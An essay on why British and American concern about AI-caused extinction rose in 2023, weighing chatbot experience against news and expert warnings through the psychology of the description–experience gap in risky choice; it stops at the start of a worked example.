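# Experienced and described risk in public concern about AI catastrophe

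## The rise in concern about AI catastrophe in 2023 and the ideas used to explain it

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparable civilisation-wide disaster, caused by AI. In 2023, more people in Britain and the United States told pollsters that they took this danger seriously than in earlier years. Psychologists have found that people weigh a danger differently when they have experienced it themselves than when they have only read about it. In the months when opinion shifted, millions of people gained direct experience of AI by talking to a capable chatbot for the first time, and many more read about chatbots and the scientists who feared where they might lead. It matters which of these did more to raise concern, because worry based on a news story may fade with the story, while worry based on using the technology may change as the technology becomes ordinary.

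### An old argument and six months of events

People argued that machines could end humanity long before 2023. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used that phrase for any danger that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed sudden ways this could happen, roughly from most to least likely in his view, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living. In his example, people give a mathematical problem to a machine far more intelligent than they are, and the machine turns the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked.

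Newspapers covered the idea too. A writer on a University of Nottingham (2023) blog searched English-language news for articles on AI and existential risk and found more than 2,000 since 2005, with interest increasing around 2017. The search ran into 2023, so some of those articles were part of that year's rise, but a regular reader could have come across the argument years earlier.

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose and keeps track of the conversation. It was a free research preview, built on a model that had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). Much of its ability was therefore months old at release, but it was new that anyone could try it. Over a million people did so within days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT*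 (2023) reports that the service passed 100 million monthly users within two months, a record for a web application at the time.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, came next. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and eventually had 31,810 signatories. The books and papers it cited to support its claim of danger, including a later book by Bostrom, were mostly from before ChatGPT.

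On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building AI systems.

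Public opinion shifted over roughly the same period. YouGov (2023) found that the share of Britons who picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 7% to 17%. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reported that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% of Americans in January 2023 were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in April 2015. Answers about jobs, quality of life and whether AI would do more good or harm overall hardly changed between the two polls.

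This rise in concern is hard to explain by new arguments, since the argument had barely changed, or by harm from AI. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it, much as residents of flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. On that account, concern should not have risen until after a disaster, but there had been no comparable AI disaster by early 2023. More of the public named AI as a possible cause of human extinction within months of ChatGPT's release, even though about three in four of the Americans who had tried it by March told Pew Research Center that it had been at least somewhat useful.

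### The doctor and the parent

A parent deciding whether to have a child vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis might read on a government website that up to 1 child in 1,000 will develop a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 will have seizures. The doctor has the same figures, but also remembers many vaccinations, nearly all of them uneventful. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues use this case in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to introduce two ways of learning about a risk. A decision from description rests on a summary of the possible outcomes and their probabilities, like the one on the website. A decision from experience rests on outcomes the person has encountered one by one, with no stated probabilities. The doctor has both kinds of knowledge, so the psychologists ran experiments in which each person got only one.

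Memory can give a very different impression of a risk than the statistic does. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen one of these seizures, and a better than one in three chance of never having seen the high fever either. A doctor who has seen neither remembers nothing that would encourage caution. The parent has no memories of uneventful vaccinations to draw on and is reading the word "seizures" on a screen.

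In laboratory experiments, people who sampled outcomes themselves chose as if rare events were less likely than they are, while people who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

The finding seems to give the wrong prediction when applied directly to AI. A regular chatbot user is in the doctor's position, having had hundreds of conversations without a catastrophe, and should worry less than someone who only reads warnings. A wave of new users should therefore have reduced concern.

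The analogy is loose, though, because each vaccination is a new chance for the side effect to occur, whereas a chat about a recipe carries no comparable chance of extinction. The chat does show the user what a machine can now do, and Americans seem to have changed their views in response. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that Jason Jones and Steven Skiena compared representative samples from 2021 and 2023 and found that adults had become more confident in AI's capabilities.

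The idea of described risk also fits only loosely, because no website gives agreed odds of AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Members of the public who learn about AI catastrophe by description mostly get an argument or a famous scientist's opinion, and rarely a number.

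### Concern, judged likelihood and priority

Pollsters have asked at least three different questions about AI catastrophe: how worried people are (concern), how likely they think it is (judged likelihood), and how high they rank it among other issues (priority). People who quote the results often treat these as the same.

Being concerned about a catastrophe is different from thinking it likely, though the two can look the same. In a poll of 1,000 US adult citizens in April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to. For "an act of God", 42% were concerned but 62% thought it likely, so many people expect that ending, or at least allow for it, without worrying about it. The levels of concern also do not fit the rules of probability. Only 43% were concerned about the end of humanity in general,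 while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, even though the general case includes the nuclear one. These answers make no sense as judgements of odds, but they make better sense as reports of feeling, because a named weapon stirs more feeling than an abstraction does.

Many people consider AI safety important without thinking that AI is likely to cause human extinction. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, a series of polls on representative samples of US adults. In the May to July 2023 wave, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 72.4% agreed that the safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world. So at least about a quarter of respondents agreed with the second statement but not the first. These views are consistent, because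 a 5% chance of everyone dying would justify a great deal of attention, and "safety" also covers harms well short of extinction.

The measures can also move separately over time. In Britain, support for government contingency plans against threats from robots and AI rose 20 points in about a year, to 64%, according to YouGov, while the share of people expecting a human extinction event of any kind in their lifetime stayed at 9–11%. The rise in Britons naming AI as a likely cause of extinction came from a question that asked them to choose up to three causes, so AI could be chosen more often without anyone thinking extinction had come closer. The American figure that rose to 52% came from a question about AI in daily life, so it would include people who fear losing a job to software but have never thought about extinction.

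### Why the timing leaves the cause open

First-hand use of chatbots, press coverage and expert warnings all grew within the same six months. ChatGPT came first, but people's use of it probably doesn't explain the whole rise in concern. Pew Research Center found that in mid-March 2023, 58% of US adults had heard of ChatGPT and only 14% had tried it. Anthis and colleagues found that the share agreeing that AI may be harmful to "me personally" rose eight points, from 50.7% in late 2021 to 58.7% in April–May 2023. If users started out with the same views as everyone else, about half of them already agreed, and persuading all the rest would have raised the national figure by about seven points. Use could still have contributed a good deal, because more people had presumably tried a chatbot by May and the survey has a three-point margin of error.

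The timing of news coverage gives some support to the idea that the press drove the rise in concern. Online coverage of ChatGPT picked up only in January and February 2023, as the Columbia Journalism Review shows. *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, an essay on the technology blog Techdirt, describes what followed as a competition in headlines that by June had reached the cover of TIME magazine, with the words "The End of Humanity". But in late January, a Monmouth University survey found that people who had heard a lot of AI news were about as worried for the human race as people who had heard little or none. The survey took place when coverage was only starting to increase, and it relied on people's own accounts of what they had heard.

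Expert warnings have the clearest dates of the proposed explanations, and some came too late to explain the early polling. Monmouth's interviewers finished on 30 January, seven weeks before the pause letter and four months before the extinction statement, so neither can explain the 55%. The statement's own press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already believed AI threatens humanity's future. But Monmouth's previous reading was nearly eight years old, so most of its eleven-point rise could have come in 2017, or in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The other two series on harm or extinction date the rise only slightly more precisely, with earlier readings in late 2021 and February 2022. Anthis and colleagues name LaMDA, ChatGPT and the pause letter together as the events that caught the public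 imagination, but their data can't separate the effects of the three.

More frequent polling would have helped only partly, because the three influences affected one another. One of the most-read stories of that winter was a New York Times columnist's account of his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the paper printed parts of the exchange. His experience reached readers as a description, though one far more concrete than any statistic. The pause letter cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a study of early experiments with it, so experts were reacting to the same systems as everyone else.

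Comparing users with non-users at a single moment gives only weak evidence that using AI causes worry. In the April poll by YouGov, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. This is the opposite of what the vaccine case would suggest. But 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, against 30% of those over 64, so if the frequent users were mostly young, age explains some of the gap. Non-users were also less worried about several other ways humanity could end, though not about nuclear weapons. The age pattern is itself uncertain, because three months earlier Monmouth had found the reverse, with 61% of people aged 55 and over worried and 46% of those under 35. Monmouth reached a random sample by telephone and YouGov used an online panel of volunteers, which may account for part of the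 contradiction but hardly all of it.

Before-and-after studies provide better evidence because the researcher controls what people see or hear. In early 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on public awareness of extinction risks, showed people media items and recorded their concern on a scale of 0 to 10 separately from their estimated probability of extinction. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026, where Soares gave a short talk on why advanced AI could kill everyone and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Probability estimates rose most among those who had heard only a little about the subject,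 by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered their estimate.

An hour-long talk can raise both how likely people think an AI catastrophe is and how much priority they give it, even when they have no new AI system to try. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, one of the two researchers gave the talk, and there was no comparison group, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about the general public. The study also did not test how the same people would have answered after an hour alone with a chatbot. Comparing the two would require randomly assigning people to the talk or the chatbot and asking both groups the same questions.

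## How people weigh rare events when they learn from experience

Psychologists found the description–experience gap by comparing how people choose between small gambles when they are told the odds and when they learn them from experience. The results don't apply directly to a catastrophe that would happen only once, but the experiments show how a run of harmless outcomes, or a single bad one, changes how much a rare event influences people's choices.

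### Reading the odds and pressing the button

In the 2004 experiment, Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to make a series of choices between two options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a computer screen. The other half saw only two buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from the option behind that button. Presses were free, and students could make as many as they liked, in any order. The experimenters encouraged them to continue until they felt confident, and they then chose which button to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, and each point was worth 2 cents.

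*The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, describes one student's choice between two buttons. One always gave 3 points, and the other gave 4 points four times in five and otherwise nothing. The student tried the sure button seven times and saw a 3 each time, then tried the risky one eight times and saw seven 4s and one 0. She then chose the risky button, as did 88% of the students who sampled, compared with only 36% of those who read the odds.

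This procedure is called the sampling method, and it lets people learn about the buttons without winning or losing money as they do so. Researchers also use two feedback methods, in which every press wins or loses money. With partial feedback, people see only the outcome of the button they pressed, so they must give up a turn on the button they prefer to learn about the other one. With full feedback, they also see what the other button would have paid.

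Greg Barron and Ido Erev had already used partial feedback in 2003 to study the same choice between a sure 3 and a likely 4. Their participants took the risky option 63% of the time, compared with 20% of the people to whom the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described the choice in the 1970s. But Barron and Erev's participants chose repeatedly, and repetition alone might have changed their behaviour. The 2004 experiment ruled this out, because the students made only one real choice per problem and their choices still closely matched the earlier ones made from feedback.

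Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in five of the six, and always in the direction expected if people who sample give a rare event less weight than people who read about it. Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 20% or less, a cut-off they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

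The problem that most resembled a disaster offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss works like an insurance premium. Of the 25 students who read the odds, 16 (64%) chose the certain loss, compared with 7 of the 25 (28%) who sampled.

### Decision weights

The standard way to value a gamble is to multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results. A 10% chance of losing 32 is worth 0.1 × (−32) = −3.2, slightly worse than a certain loss of 3. The difference was worth less than half a cent to the students, so neither choice was foolish.

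Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, replaces the probability in this sum with a decision weight, which measures how much an outcome influences the choice. Researchers infer the weights from people's choices, without asking how likely they think the outcomes are. When people read the odds, their choices usually imply weights that are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. This would explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* recounts one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, in which 80% of people preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same.

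If the students took points at face value, the gamble in the disaster problem looked worse than the certain loss whenever they gave the rare loss a decision weight above 3/32, or about 9.4%. The true probability, 10%, is just above that threshold. Someone who chooses as if the chance were 15% accepts the certain loss of 3 points, while someone who chooses as if it were 6% gambles. The problem therefore detects small distortions well, but a large difference in the share of people gambling does not show that the distortion was large.

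People can give a rare event little weight in their choices even when they know roughly how often it happens. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, report that when researchers asked people how often a rare outcome had come up during sampling, the answers were about right or a little too high. If the same holds for public opinion, concern about AI catastrophe, or the priority people give it, could fall even if they still judge it just as likely.

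### How small samples hide rare events

The simplest reason for underweighting is that many people, like the doctor who has never seen a seizure, never meet the rare event. If it has probability p on each draw, and the draws are independent, the chance of missing it in all n draws is:

(1 − p)^n

The students drew a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. An event with a probability of 10% has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of not appearing in seven draws. Students who never saw the event did not know it was possible, because nobody had told them what the buttons could produce.

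One problem offered a 10% chance of winning 32, and the median student drew seven times from that button. By the formula, about 12 of the 25 students should have missed the prize in their draws, but 18 did (17 by the count in the later chapter). Some students stopped well before seven draws, which made them more likely to miss it, and luck may explain the rest of the difference.

Students' choices depended strongly on what they had seen. In the disaster problem, 12 students saw the loss of 32 less often than its probability implied, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, only six gambled.

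Longer samples can still misrepresent how often a rare event occurs. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option where the event has a 10% chance. The event should come up twice in 20 draws, and 285 people see exactly that. Another 323 see it three or more times, and 392 see it once or never. The average is still two, because those who see the event too often offset those who see it too seldom. Small samples therefore give the population as a whole about the right amount of experience, but more people see too little of the danger than too much.

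Erev uses the same formula to work out when most people will miss an event altogether. This happens when (1 − p)^n is greater than one half, that is, when n is less than log(0.5)/log(1 − p). For an event with a 5% chance on each draw, the limit is 13 draws. For a 1 in 1,000 event it is 692, so a person who faced such a danger every day for almost two years would, more likely than not, see nothing go wrong.

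### How recent outcomes crowd out earlier ones

People who have experienced a rare event may still give it little weight if it happened some time ago. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and used each half to predict the student's final choice. The earlier half predicted 59% of choices correctly and the later half 75%. Giving more weight to recent outcomes tends to reduce the weight of rare events, since the last few outcomes seldom include one.

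A simple learning rule describes how this could work:

V(t) = (1 − φ)V(t−1) + φx(t)

Here V(t) is a person's overall impression of an option after round t, and x(t) is the outcome of that round. The number φ (phi), between 0 and 1, sets how far each new outcome shifts the impression. Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, use the same rule with different letters and point out that it requires little memory, because a person has to remember only one number.

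A new outcome enters the impression with weight φ, and each later round multiplies that weight by (1 − φ). After ten safe rounds, the weight of a bad outcome falls to (1 − φ)^10 of its original value, which is 35% if φ is 0.1 and 11% if φ is 0.2.

Suppose someone has taken the gamble from the disaster problem many times without a loss, so V is 0, and then loses 32. The table shows V just after the loss and during the safe rounds that follow. For comparison, the gamble's true average is −3.2 and the certain loss is −3.

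| Safe rounds since the loss | V if φ = 0.1 | V if φ = 0.2 | V if φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.2 | −6.4 | −28.8 |
| 1 | −2.9 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −4.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −2.1 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

When φ is 0.2, the gamble looks twice as bad just after the loss as it really is. Concern overshoots because the loss gets a weight of φ, when its fair weight is its probability, p. The overshoot is larger for rarer events, so with the same φ, a 1 in 1,000 disaster would get 200 times its fair weight.

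The impression then recovers. By the fourth safe round, the gamble looks better than the certain loss again, and by the tenth it looks much better than it should. This loss happens once in ten rounds on average, so about two-thirds of the time, at least four safe rounds have passed since the last one. The person is therefore too worried for short periods and not worried enough for longer ones, even though V is right on average over a long run.

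Spektor and Wulff found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two experiments with 246 people. In each round, participants chose between a safe option and two risky ones, which usually earned more but occasionally caused an "accident" that lost them 20 points. They then saw the results of all three options. Most people fell into one of two groups based on their estimated φ. About a third had values of 0.85 or more, so only the last outcome or two mattered to them. Nearly two-thirds had values of 0.15 or less and took much more of their past experience into account.

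Both groups chose the safe option more often straight after an accident. The people with short memories returned to their usual choices one round later, while the others stayed somewhat more cautious for at least two more rounds. A φ of 0.16 fitted the group's overall choices quite well but described almost no individual. A smooth decline in a population's average concern could likewise come from a mix of people who forget at once and people who hardly forget at all.

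The rule also misses part of how people respond when they face the same choice many times. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, describe a reaction to rare outcomes that falls and then rises. In the experiments that Erev summarises, people were least likely to act on a rare, extreme outcome three rounds after it, and most likely 11 to 16 rounds after it.

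Erev's explanation is that people look for patterns and rely on earlier moments that resemble the present one. In an example with a 10% chance of a loss, a person in round 64 who has just had three safe rounds can draw on about 44 similar moments. A person who had a loss in one of the last three rounds can draw on only about five, and these may well include none in which another loss followed. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect of rare events* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) found that rare losses had this wavy effect under full feedback but not under partial feedback. It is unclear what effect pattern-seeking would have after the first incident of its kind, when people have no similar moments to recall.

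Worry also fades only if people keep experiencing safe outcomes. Under partial feedback, someone who has a bad outcome may avoid that option and never learn that it is usually harmless. Hertwig and Erev call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. They mention evidence that people who grew up when shares did badly still invest cautiously decades later, so the effects of a bad experience can last when people avoid its cause.

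### How large the gap is

The 36-point gap of 2004 was unusually large. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, collected 80 original data sets that used the sampling method, with more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. The average gap was 9.7 points when measured by how many choices fitted underweighting of the rarest event, and 13.4 points when measured by how often prospect theory, with its usual weights, predicted the choice correctly.

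The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and it grew as the event became rarer. It was about 7.5 points when both options were risky, and it almost disappeared on the simpler measure. One likely reason is that both options can then contain a rare event, so the distortions partly cancel out.

People also drew few samples in the larger data set. The median was 20 draws per problem, and in 36% of cases the person missed at least one possible outcome. People drew somewhat more when they could lose money.

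The evidence on recency was weaker. In the sampling experiments, recent draws predicted choices better than earlier ones when people could decide when to stop, but not when the experimenter set the number of draws. Wulff and colleagues suspect that people tend to stop soon after seeing certain outcomes, which would make the last draws look influential even if people remembered the earlier ones just as well. The split-half result from 2004 is therefore weak support for the learning rule. Feedback experiments such as those that Spektor and Wulff reanalysed support it better. They are also more like living with a danger, because people can't decide when the outcomes will stop.

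### Is the gap only sampling error?

Critics soon argued that the gap was weak evidence about how people think. In 2006, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar reanalysed the 2004 data using the frequencies the students had seen instead of the true probabilities. Prospect theory, which gives rare events extra weight, then explained the choices well. On this view, people who sample choose much as other people do, but from misleading information. The results of the disaster problem fit this view fairly well. Among students who saw the loss at least as often as expected, 46% gambled, not far above the 36% among those who read the odds.

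Wulff and colleagues found that the gap usually shrank but remained when people had seen the rare event as often as its probability implies, which suggests that sampling error is not the whole explanation. Studies that reduced or removed sampling error still had an average gap of 14.8 points, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. In the other studies, some people happened to see outcomes at close to their true rates. Six problems had enough of these cases to analyse, and the gap appeared in five.

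Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested several possible causes of the gap in one experiment, with 198 people in five groups. One group read the odds for a deck of cards. A second group turned over all 40 cards one at a time, knew that this was the whole deck, and could see a record of the cards on the screen while choosing. This group had the same information as the first but had learned it from experience. The other three groups also turned over cards, but one had no on-screen record, one did not know whether it had seen the whole deck, and one lacked that knowledge and saw fewer than half of the cards.

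Overall, the people who turned over cards gave rare events 9.35 points less weight than the readers did, almost exactly the average that Wulff and colleagues had found. Seeing too few rare cards was the only cause that had a statistically significant effect by itself. Every other change moved choices in the same direction, but with about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. There were some signs that taking away the record also lowered the weight of rare events, which would suggest that memory plays a role.

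Cubitt and colleagues also estimated decision weights. People gave rare events too much weight both when they read the odds and when they turned over cards that showed a representative sample. "Underweighting" may therefore be a misleading name for the effect of experience. People who have seen a danger as often as it occurs may still give it too much weight, and the low weights may come mostly from people who have seen it less often than that.

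In *Sample decisions with description and experience*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) raised a different objection, that even a perfectly representative sample leaves a person less certain than a stated probability does. They imagine a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that has earned $12 million for one firm and nothing for four others. The new product is the better bet if its true chance of success is above 16.7%. If the manager reads that the chance is 20%, she can be sure that the new product is the better bet. If she has only seen one success in five, and started with no opinion about the chance, there is a 26% probability that the old product is better. Keeping the old product counts as underweighting in these studies, but it is easier to defend when she has only the sample.

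To separate this uncertainty from experience itself, Klingebiel and Zhu added a group who read a record of someone else's draws, so they had the same incomplete evidence as the people who sampled. In two experiments with 513 people, about a third of the gap came from having to infer the odds from a sample. The other two-thirds was the difference between people who drew the sample and people who only read the record, but this difference was not statistically significant in a comparison of the odds of underweighting. Klingebiel and Zhu excluded cases where the person saw only one of the possible outcomes, so their figures leave out a major cause of the gap.

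Their estimates give some idea of the size of the distortion. They used a formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, which turns a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

People give small probabilities too much weight when γ (gamma) is below 1 and too little when it is above 1. Klingebiel and Zhu estimated γ at 0.78 for people who read probabilities, 0.94 for people who read a record of draws and 1.22 for people who drew for themselves. With these values, the three groups give a 10% chance a weight of about 15%, 11% and 6%. In the disaster problem, people gamble if that weight is below 9.4%, so the first two groups would accept the certain loss and the third would gamble. However, the estimates are imprecise and their margins of error overlap.

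The dispute over why people neglect rare events matters less for very rare dangers, because almost everyone's experience of them is free of disaster and both sides agree that people choose differently when they have never experienced an event. The cause matters more for whether a warning can help. If people neglect a rare danger because they don't know about it, telling them should correct much of the problem, but if safe experience makes people give it less weight even when they know the odds, a single warning will wear off.

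### When people have both a description and experience

The people who sampled in 2004 did not know what outcomes were possible, whereas someone who has read a warning about AI catastrophe knows of that outcome without having experienced it. Klingebiel and Zhu report that in studies where experimenters told samplers about every possible outcome, people showed little underweighting of rare events and sometimes overweighted them. Hertwig and Erev also describe evidence that simply mentioning an outcome increases its influence on choices.

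Repeated safe outcomes can still outweigh a description of the risk. Erev reports an experiment in which people read the exact odds of two options, a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, and then chose between them 25 times. They saw no results for the first five rounds, and 51% chose the certain loss. After five more rounds, in which they saw mostly harmless results, 65% chose the gamble, though the odds had not changed.

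In general, people do not seem to trust descriptions more than their own experience, or the reverse. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur asked people to choose between an option they had read about and one they had sampled. Participants showed no general preference for either in the first experiment, which had 246 people, or in the second. In the first experiment, whether the rarest event belonged to the described or the sampled option also made no difference to how much weight people gave it.

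The gap can be unstable, even within the same research. When people chose between two described options or two sampled ones, the first experiment found the usual gap, with choices fitting overweighting in 48% of cases after reading and 43% after sampling. The next experiment used different gambles and found the reverse, with 49% after reading and 55% after sampling. The change of gambles may be the reason, since Wulff and colleagues had already found that the gap depends heavily on the type of choice.

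Researchers have nonetheless applied the idea to real dangers. Elke Weber, one of the psychologists who ran the 2004 experiment, used it to explain why climate change alarms people so little. Hertwig and Erev expect rare risks to cause too little concern until they occur and too much afterwards, though they say it is an open question how long the extra concern lasts. The prediction for public opinion is that people give a rare disaster less weight after a long safe period, and much more weight for a short time after a vivid incident.

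## What a conversation with a chatbot is experience of

One explanation of the rise in concern is that millions of people used a chatbot for the first time, and this made AI catastrophe seem plausible to them. On this view, using a chatbot counts as experience, which moves people more than description does. Some people's accounts of themselves fit this explanation well. In May 2023, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, wrote that he had noticed many previously unworried people become much more worried about AI catastrophe after trying a newly released model like GPT-4. He had expected these models to improve fast, but part of him was still surprised when he tried one.

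### Testing the explanation

Chatbot use alone cannot account for the change in the American polls, because too few people had used one. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* (2023) reports that only 18% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT by late July. The share of adults who were mostly concerned about AI in daily life rose by 14 points. If users started out with the same views as everyone else, 62% of them were not yet mostly concerned, and even if all of those had become so, the national share would have risen by only about 11 points (0.62 × 18). At least three points would have to come from people who had never tried ChatGPT.

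The data on age and awareness also fit the explanation poorly. Among adults who had heard of ChatGPT, about 40% of those under 30 had used it, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. Yet Pew Research Center found that 61% of the older group and 42% of the younger group were mostly concerned about AI in daily life. Concern rose by 19 points among people who had heard a little about AI and by 16 among those who had heard a lot. These questions were not about extinction, though, and polls on extinction give mixed results on whether younger or older people worry more.

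The claim that experience moves people more than description is too broad. In the sampling experiments, people who learned from experience usually gave a rare disaster less weight than people who read a description of it. Description can also change minds on its own. At the Harvard book event, where nobody had a chatbot to try, Kestin and Soares found that nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Ten people is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the event having worked by giving newcomers arguments that the experts already knew.

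Using a chatbot gives people experience of capability, meaning what a technology can do. This bears on future harm, but it differs from experience of outcomes, which means encountering the harm itself or its absence. Psychologists who study the description–experience gap have mostly studied outcomes, and the best-known attempt to apply their work to a global danger also concerned outcomes.

### Why climate change caused so little alarm

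Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, asked why the public worried so much less about climate change than climate scientists did. She argued that worry, more than calculation, gets people to protect themselves. In her account, people come to feel at risk either by suffering bad consequences themselves, usually more than once, or by thinking through a statistical summary from experts, and personal experience is more effective.

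Most people knew about warming only from summaries, because serious and noticeable effects were still rare in many regions. Weber thought that even American farmers and fishermen might not see enough of these effects from year to year to become alarmed. Scientists who worked in the Arctic or on Pacific islands had seen the damage, and their training also made them more willing to trust a model's output. Weber expected the public to become alarmed if a disaster struck and people blamed it on warming, but she feared that by then it might be too late to act.

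Much of this was extrapolated from small gambles. In *Why Do We Want to Delay Actions on Climate Change?* (2010), Dutt and Gonzalez tested it more directly with 101 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student chose between paying a carbon tax of $1,400 now and waiting, with some chance of a much larger tax in 10 or 100 years. About half read the terms, while the others, the samplers, pressed unmarked buttons to find out what could happen. When the chance of the larger tax was 5%, samplers chose to wait 74% of the time, and students who had read the terms did so 50% of the time. Most samplers had tried the waiting button only once or twice, so few had seen the larger tax. Samplers who saw it less often than its probability implied chose to wait in 70 of 88 cases, compared with 4 of 12 for the rest.

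The experiment supports Weber's account of how people could learn to be calm about a danger, though it represented climate change only as a financial cost. There is also evidence that people were as calm about climate change as she described. *Seeing Is Believing* (Weber, 2020) reports that when one of her doctoral students asked people to rate many hazards, climate change scored far below average on dread, a measure of how catastrophic and uncontrollable a danger seems. Extreme weather scored high. But Weber had also come to think that people notice what fits their beliefs, so two neighbours might live through the same storm and only one of them see it as evidence of climate change.

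### Capability without harm

Weber's argument does not apply to AI in 2023. Nobody had lived through an AI catastrophe either, so if alarm depends on experiencing harm, ChatGPT should not have changed how many people feared one.

A simple reading of the laboratory finding fits even worse, since it predicts that concern falls as people use chatbots more. Some survey results do appear to match that prediction. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that most non-users had a low opinion of both the abilities and the effects of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, while users overwhelmingly had a good opinion of both. But only 6.5% of participants were non-users, and people who dislike a technology are less likely to take it up. The users' answers still suggest that people can be impressed by what AI can do without being afraid of it.

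The simple prediction fails because the argument for AI catastrophe is about systems far more capable than a chatbot of 2022. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is 8% now, and it rises to 10% if you reach the first mile and find no sign, even though the water is as calm as before and nobody has been hurt. Another half mile of calm water would not lower the risk.

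Someone who had expected machines to remain clumsy with language for decades learned otherwise by trying ChatGPT, and then had one less reason to think that more dangerous systems were far away.

Dutt and Gonzalez describe a similar earlier experiment of their own. Participants tried to hold carbon dioxide at a target level in a computer simulation, and afterwards they were less willing to wait before acting on climate change than people who had not used it. The participants learned how hard the gas is to control without experiencing a flood, which is closer to what a chatbot user learns than to what a flood victim learns.

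Even regular users may have no experience of harms that chatbots can already cause. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge the senders of messages that AI may have written, suggests that readers are so unsuspicious partly because few have ever received a convincing message and then discovered that AI wrote it. Someone can write such messages with ChatGPT, and so know that it can be done, without ever having had the embarrassment of falling for one.

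### A worked example

A small calculation shows how seeing a capability could change what someone believes. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

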